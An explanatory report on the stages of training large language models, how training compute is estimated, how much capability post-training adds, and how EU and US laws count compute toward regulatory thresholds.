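# Measuring AI Capability Before or After Fine-Tuning, and What the Timing Does to Regulatory Thresholds

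## What are the stages of a model's life, and what can be measured at each?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which the developer sets by training. The first large training run, called pre-training, adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting a very large and varied body of text, and gives the model most of its general abilities. In post-training, which includes all later training, the developer uses smaller sets of chosen examples and scored exercises to make the model better at following instructions, writing code or working through long problems. Software tools and extra computing time can raise its performance further after training ends.

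Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have attached duties to the most powerful AI models, so they have had to decide how to identify these models and when in development to do so. Many of their rules rely on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can work out early. Capability, meaning what a model can do, can be measured only by testing, and the results differ between stages of development. Experts have not agreed on the right stage to measure it.

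Most developers keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, published them for its Olmo 3 family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described each stage in *Olmo 3* and released the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The table follows the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Nvidia H100s, a common chip for AI training.

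| Stage | Olmo 3 32B | What exists to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Recipe developed on smaller models | A compute budget; results from small trial models |
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens; 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024 | Training loss; scores of checkpoints |
| Midtraining and long-context extension | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, then one more of 100 billion; about 2.5 days | The base model's scores |
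| Supervised fine-tuning | Four trial runs of 36 hours on 256 chips each, then 12 hours of evaluation and merging | A first version that follows instructions |
| Preference training | 18 hours for a set of trial runs on 64 chips each; several days in practice | A second post-trained checkpoint |
| Reinforcement learning | About 5 days | The finished model, with or without tools |
| Update after release | 21 more days on 224 chips | A new version, Olmo 3.1 Think |

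### Planning and the compute budget

Before training starts, a developer has a plan but no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes what the developer typically knows at this stage. Three to twelve months before training, it knows the approximate parameter count and the maximum computing power available. It knows the architecture and the amount of training data one to three months ahead, and checks the settings with small trial runs in the last two to six weeks. In the final days or two weeks, it fixes the configuration and commits the chips, and from then on its estimate of the total computation is reliable. The training run usually takes two to six months. These timings are approximate because few companies publish them.

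The unit of the estimate is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of such operations over the whole run, as distinct from a chip's speed, which is a number of operations per second. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives the total:

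C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction (the forward pass), the program multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the network (the backward pass), using two operations per parameter to carry the error back to the previous layer and two more to calculate how the parameter should change.

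For the main run of Olmo 3 32B, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

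A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of training, and the share of peak speed achieved in practice. The Olmo team reports about 41% of peak, and an H100 peaks near 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the chips and days in the table come to roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third more than the formula gives. Part of the excess arises because the reported days include time lost to crashes and restarts. Disagreement of this size is normal. Across 23 estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

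Legal thresholds are far enough apart that such an error usually doesn't change which ones a model crosses. Under the EU AI Act, 10²³ FLOP is one sign that a model is general-purpose, and a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be one "with systemic risk", which carries extra duties. Both estimates for Olmo 3 32B fall between these thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the lower threshold corresponds to a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the formula.

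### Pre-training and the base model

The training loss is the first measurement of the model itself, and it is available once the run begins. It measures how badly the model predicts the text it is processing, and the developer gets it continuously without extra computation. But it is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show whether the model can solve an equation or find a flaw in a program. To find that out, the developer has to test a checkpoint.

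Models with little training score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so their scores cannot be used to tell which of two training recipes is better. For their small trial models, Ettinger and colleagues instead measured the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, per byte of the answer's text. This measure can improve well before the model starts to answer correctly.

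The model at the end of pre-training is called the base model. The Olmo team counts two short stages as part of pre-training, "midtraining" on material rich in mathematics and code, and an extension that lets the model handle long documents. A base model continues text and does not reliably respond to a question by answering it, so its test results depend heavily on how the tester presents the task. Olmo 3 Base 32B scores 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the final Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2%. The team used different test suites for the two models, so the gap reflects both the additional training and the difference in testing.

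### From the base model to the released one

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. For Olmo the next step was direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable and the worse one less so. In reinforcement learning the model then produces its own attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. A tester can examine the checkpoint from each step separately if the developer keeps it and gives access. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares 21 published checkpoints, with a base model, a fine-tuned model and a later "aligned" model from each of seven families.

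Commercial developers generally add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and they may also add external filters. After that, a low score on a dangerous task may mean either that the model can't do the task or only that it refuses to. Some developers therefore keep a post-trained version without refusal training or external filters for testing, often called "helpful-only".

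A developer's staff may use a model for some time before the public can. They often use it with scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts without changing its parameters. A test at this stage measures the model and its scaffolding together. The same parameters can produce different scores depending on the tools, the number of attempts and the inference compute (the computation the model uses to answer). The released model, which outsiders reach through a service or download as a file, usually has the safety training and may also have the filters. Testing it shows what an ordinary user can get from the model at the time of the test.

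Development can continue after release. The Olmo team published its model and then resumed its best reinforcement-learning run for another three weeks, using about 113,000 chip-hours, or about 12% as many as the main pre-training run. Other companies or private individuals can also fine-tune a model, which makes them downstream modifiers. If they work from a downloaded copy, the original developer sees neither their computation nor their test results. EU guidance therefore has a separate rule for them, which depends on whether they used more than a third of the original model's compute, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

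### A proxy and a test

Compute matters to regulators because it tends to correlate with risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a chain of loose correlations in which more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and defend it only as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. The choice of safeguards should then depend on tests of capability.

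Olmo shows how loosely compute can track capability. Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about the same size and was trained on roughly six times as many tokens, so the formula assigns it about six times the compute. Despite that difference, the Olmo team's own tests show mixed results. Olmo 3.1 Think is ahead on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9), and behind on the science questions of GPQA (57.5 against 67.3) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (83.3 against 90.2). This fits earlier research reported by Erben and colleagues, in which compute predicts average performance over many tasks to some degree but predicts performance on a single task poorly. Regulators who worry about one particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, are therefore using compute where it is weakest as a proxy.

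A model can fail a test because the instructions were poor or because it lacked a tool it needed, so its score is best read as a minimum for what it can do. Getting a model to show its best performance, which testers call elicitation, takes time and skill. Testing is also impossible at the planning stage, because no model exists yet.

### Three questions about timing

People who ask whether to measure a model before or after fine-tuning may be asking up to what stage computation counts towards a threshold, when someone tests the model, or when a legal duty begins. These questions can have different answers.

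Suppose a developer in the EU plans to spend 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ on post-training. A recital of the AI Act, an explanatory passage in its preamble, counts the compute used to improve a model "prior to deployment", including fine-tuning. On that reading the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, although pre-training alone would fall below it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that they will cross the threshold. This developer must therefore report the model before it exists, partly because of fine-tuning that is months away. Testing continues long after notification, since the guidelines call for risk assessment throughout the model's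 life, including after release. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, but they would have evaluators apply fine-tuning and other enhancements before testing, because people will use the enhanced model. These positions are consistent, since the first concerns when to measure compute and the second concerns when to measure capability.

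### Why the stages are hard to separate

All of this depends on knowing where a stage ends, which developers increasingly cannot say. The Olmo team put instructions and worked-out reasoning into its midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training, so its base model has already had some of the training that fine-tuning would otherwise supply. The team also made a variant that goes directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning. Even the term "base model" can be ambiguous. The InternLM2 family has two published candidates, one with more pre-training than the other, and *Coopshift* had to rely on the documentation to identify which one the fine-tuned model came from.

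If a developer keeps training the same model month after month, compute accumulates with no clear start or finish. Erben and colleagues point out that this removes the moment of commitment they would use to trigger the duty to notify. When a model is trained on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, part of the computation behind it happens outside its training run. That computation took place in a different model, possibly at a different company, and may have served several models at once.

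The formula also undercounts compute when a model trains on its own attempts, because the 6 covers only tokens that the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its attempts, including those the developer later discards, and this takes about two operations per parameter for each token. In AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from that move took about 10¹¹, so generation used about five hundred times as much compute as learning. The hardware method would count the compute used for generation, but it cannot separate it from other work on the same chips.

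The European Commission has responded by treating everything a model's developer does to it, from the start of the large pre-training run until the model goes out of use, as part of the life of a single model.

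## How much capability does a model gain after pre-training?

Fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning can raise a model's scores far more than using the same amount of computation for extra pre-training. A total of the computation used over a model's whole life doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts every FLOP equally. The gain varies widely with the task, and most of the figures come from researchers outside the companies that train the models.

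### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points more on a mathematics test and ten points more on a test of general knowledge may reflect very different amounts of progress. To compare such gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. They take the score of a model trained with compute C, add the enhancement and note the new score. They then estimate C′, the compute that an unenhanced model of the same family would need to reach the new score. The gain is the ratio of the two:

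CEG = C′ / C

Chain-of-thought prompting is a simple example. The user includes a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. Google trained its PaLM model in several sizes on the same 780 billion tokens, so by the formula 6 × N × D, the 62-billion-parameter version took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the 540-billion-parameter version about 2.5 × 10²⁴. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller model by more than moving to the larger model did. The gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ / 2.9 × 10²³, or about 9. The technique required no additional training, but it made answers up to ten times longer, so they took more compute to produce.

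Davidson and colleagues used published results and ran no experiments of their own. They covered five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Many of their figures, like the one for PaLM, are lower bounds because the published results show only that a small enhanced model beat a particular larger one. The table gives some of their results.

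| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that tries and revises solutions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
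| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (training to follow instructions) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But a gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with twenty times the compute, because extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything. The InstructGPT figure is very large because larger base models were barely better at following instructions. The measure also doesn't work when the unenhanced model can't do the task at all. For example, a bare language model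 can't run laboratory equipment, so no amount of extra compute would let it match an agent that can.

The survey covers models up to 2023, and its figures may not apply to later ones. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the value of chain-of-thought prompting with newer models, they found smaller gains. They also left open how far the gains from several enhancements add up when a developer combines them.

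### Reasoning training

Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into training. They fine-tune a model on long worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning, so that it works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in 2024. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in August 2025, estimates the gain from this training in terms of pre-training compute. Epoch AI's analysts fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's models. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute would have produced o1's score, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built from.

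On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by about 9. A similar comparison between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a central estimate of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. In a separate article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. If these rough estimates are right, adding less than 10% more compute improved performance as much as using nine times as much pre-training compute, which is a problem for any threshold based on FLOP.

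Only part of the gain comes from the training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", and Epoch AI compared both settings with the earlier model. It found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The two factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is roughly threefold for each. The gain from longer thinking requires more output for every answer, 10 to 20 times as much in this case. A tester who sets a tight limit on output would miss that part of the gain.

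Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed which model its reasoning version came from, the curve has few data points, and some test questions may have been in the training data. The gain also depends on the test. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and they improved little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Benchmarks favour the same kind of task, so the average gain on benchmarks probably overstates the gain in ordinary use.

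### Direct tests of base and post-trained models

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared versions of GPT-4 by experiment, without a fitted curve, in 2024. It ran the base model and the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023 as agents with the same simple scaffolding. The 195 tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering difficult science questions with the help of the web. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its performance had levelled off.

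The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June version on 30%. This 25-point gain is about as large as the difference METR found between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffolding. METR then tried to improve the June version further by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training another model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant because each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points.

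So a test of the GPT-4 base model would have missed most of what the released model could do. METR may have somewhat overstated the gap, since it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and left out some kinds of task at which a GPT-4 Turbo agent had failed completely. But METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, so a developer with full access might have gained more than 8 points. The later success of reasoning training suggests that much more improvement was possible.

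Small models can also improve sharply on a narrow task. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data. Its score on GSM8K rose from 45% to 68% using about 2% of the original training compute, and a 125-million-parameter model reached 63%. Before this, developers had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. The small models improved on this benchmark but still lacked the larger models' ability to reason across different subjects.

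### The share of compute spent after pre-training

According to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. For most models, outsiders have to estimate the share from whatever details are available.

Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used for pre-training. This covers supervised fine-tuning only. A fine-tuning example of 1,000 tokens takes 6 × 405 billion × 1,000, or 2.43 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Meta reported about 9,000 training steps, and Erben and colleagues guess that each step used 16,000 examples, a number carried over from pre-training.

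Post-training took a much larger share of compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Two estimates from outside DeepSeek give similar figures. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training used about 20% of the total compute. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sister model trained without supervised fine-tuning, used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training, or about 17% of the two combined. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%.

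By the developer's own figures, Olmo 3's extra reinforcement learning after release alone came to about 12% of the main pre-training run in chip-hours.

OpenAI may have gone further with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the company used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. This is also an outside estimate, and it gives no percentage. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. That growth has to slow quickly, because if reasoning training uses 10% as much compute as pre-training, one more tenfold increase makes the two equal. After that, reasoning training can't grow much faster than the developer's whole budget.

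### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A higher score after reinforcement learning may mean that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve once in fifty attempts. Researchers have debated this since 2025, mainly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code.

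Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is over 99% for k = 128. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, the model solves one of the problems in 80% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 40%, but its pass@k can't go above 50%, so the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts.

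Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the AIME problems, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check used only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, but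 also makes it lose some of them.

The way a common algorithm learns helps to explain why. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such problems a dead zone, because they are the ones from which a model would have to learn something new. Across five models,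 ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points.

Cai and colleagues overcame this by fine-tuning on a few of a teacher model's solutions to problems at the edge of the student model's ability, then applying reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times, and pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) extends what a model can solve, because here too the help came from another model.

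#### Objections to the measure

A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. On this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

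They also gave a theoretical reason why training should improve the reasoning even though the program checks only answers. Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.64 above this and the others 0.16 below it, so training favours correct reasoning. But the argument depends on the model already reasoning correctly some of the time, so it doesn't show that training creates reasoning the base model lacked.

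Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem of lucky guesses. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. On AIME, they found one for 5 out of 6. These samples are small, but the pattern also appeared in programming, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. But Wen and colleagues cite another team's finding that a trained model kept its lead on newer programming problems. Lucky guesses can therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

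#### Evidence for new ability

The total can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems through training and found that some went from unsolved to solved within 256 attempts, but more went the other way, so pass@256 fell overall. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above that of the base model on difficult benchmarks. Longer training may also help. In ProRL, an experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning cited in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model kept extending its range on some hard programming and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

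It is hard to know what a commercial model has already learned from its pre-training data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) avoided this problem by using an artificial grammar and controlling everything the model saw. On the hardest problems, the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned the individual steps in pre-training, and reinforcement learning taught it to combine them into complete solutions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a new setting only if pre-training had included some material from that setting, though about 1% was enough. It is uncertain whether large models trained on most of the internet behave like these small ones, but the experiments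 show that combining known steps can produce abilities that the base model practically lacked.

Agents, which act over many steps, may gain more than models that answer single questions. *KARL* (2026) reports that after GLM 4.5 Air was trained on search-heavy knowledge tasks, its best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. That is a large improvement, but the base model might still have caught up with more attempts, since base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more than sixteen to do so.

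The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint beforehand raised pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly. Some later results still support Yue and colleagues. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

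The dispute is partly about what counts as being able to do something. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as everything it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so in practice researchers have to limit the number of attempts, and a problem can be outside the boundary at 256 attempts and inside it at 10,000. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the effect depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. This fits most of the results, since reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability on tasks the model often solves and can add something new at the edge of what it can do.

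### What a test of the base model can show

If Yue and colleagues are right, a tester could give the base model hundreds of attempts at each task before post-training, and the tasks it never solved would probably remain out of reach after ordinary reinforcement learning. The result would still be a poor guide to the finished model's performance, because the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 with every algorithm the researchers tried. It also would not show what the model could gain from distillation or new tools.

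The method also needs a cheap and reliable way to check answers. A test with 200 tasks and 256 attempts at each produces 51,200 answers. A computer can check that many programs or sums, but it can't easily tell whether a plan for a biological experiment would work, and paying experts to read that many plans is hardly practical.

If reinforcement learning can build new abilities out of simpler ones, even thousands of failures on the full task don't show that the finished model will fail. The tester would have to look for the component skills separately and judge whether training could combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that models improved more from the same reinforcement learning when they already had habits such as checking their own work, backtracking after a mistake and breaking a problem into smaller goals. Two base models with similar scores can therefore differ greatly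 in capability after post-training, and a tester can't predict from the scores alone which one will be more capable.

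## Which computation counts towards a legal threshold?

A developer can estimate training compute before there is a model to test, but to apply a compute threshold it has to know which computation to count. The EU's rules and the newer American state laws all count fine-tuning, but they differ on what else to include, especially the computation used to generate synthetic data. For a model close to the threshold, counting one more item can subject its developer to extra duties.

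### The EU definition

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them is classified as having systemic risk. The article does not define "cumulative", but under recital 111 it includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

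The European Commission added more detailed rules in an annex to its guidelines of July 2025. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission considered it impossible to list everything that counts because training methods are too varied and change too quickly.

The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" suggests that the count ends when the model is released, but under the guidelines it continues. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, including after release, and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold. A company that continued reinforcement learning on a released model, as the Olmo team did, would have to add the new computation to the old total. The guidelines do not explain how this fits with the recital,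 and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark scores it has achieved or forecast. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model just above it has a better case than one at five times the limit. The Commission will not exempt a model because of its safety measures, and the extra duties continue to apply while it considers the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. In practice, the burden of proof falls on the developer above the threshold and on the Commission below it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,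 whichever is higher.

The guidelines define relevant compute more narrowly for the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models. A developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²² FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10²² FLOP to generate private training data. The total is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but the model stays below the threshold because generating the data did not update its parameters.

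### What the Commission counts

The table shows how the annex treats the main kinds of computation for the 10²⁵ threshold.

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters go into the final model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
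| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded samples can add a lot to the compute a developer must count. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It must count the compute for generating all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. If both models are the same size, the samples are equally long, and each token takes two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, then generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. Counting only the training step would leave out most of the compute.

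Experiments are excluded because they improve the model only through what the staff learn from them. A company may train hundreds of trial models to find a better training recipe, and none of that compute counts towards the model that uses the recipe. Evaluations are excluded because they measure the model without improving it. Counting them would also give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less.

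The exclusion for distillation is harder to justify on the basis of capability. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁴. The smaller model may get much of its ability from the larger one, but its count includes only its own training and the generation of any private data. The company may have separate duties for the larger model even if it never sells access to it. According to the European Commission's FAQ, using a model for internal processes can count as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to a product for others.

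Developers can use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties. They count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so developers who estimate compute from the number of chips and the days they ran must use the chip's peak speed for the number format they used.

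The long list of exclusions makes the hardware method harder to use. Records of chip use include everything that ran on the chips, and Erben and colleagues note that these records can't separate two processes running on the same chip at once. A developer would have to calculate the excluded work some other way and subtract it, or run it on separate machines. Erben and colleagues therefore advised against a definition that excludes particular techniques.

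### The American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first government measure with a compute threshold. It required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it on taking office. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, estimates of training compute at that time usually covered only the final pre-training run, with the EU AI Act as an exception.

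State legislators have since written later training into their definitions.

| Measure | Status | Threshold | Treatment of later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10²⁶ operations | Usual meaning of training compute at the time: final pre-training run |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning | Above this, the fine-tuned version is a separate covered model |
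| California SB 53 | Approved September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Signed December 2025, then amended | 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute | Also covers models distilled from a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | In effect from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Nearly the same wording as SB 53 |

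SB 1047 would have judged a fine-tuned version by the fine-tuning compute alone. Fine-tuning a covered model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a "derivative" of that model, while using 4 × 10²⁵ would have produced a new model. The governor approved California's later law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025. That law instead uses a running total, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the cumulative compute from initial training and from subsequent fine-tuning or modifications.

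New York's law moved closer to California's within a few months. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared the two laws and listed the inclusion of fine-tuning only for California. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition, which includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", as almost a copy of California's. The amendment also removed the cost requirement and the provision on distillation, which had made New York the only state to treat a distilled model as a frontier model regardless of its own compute.

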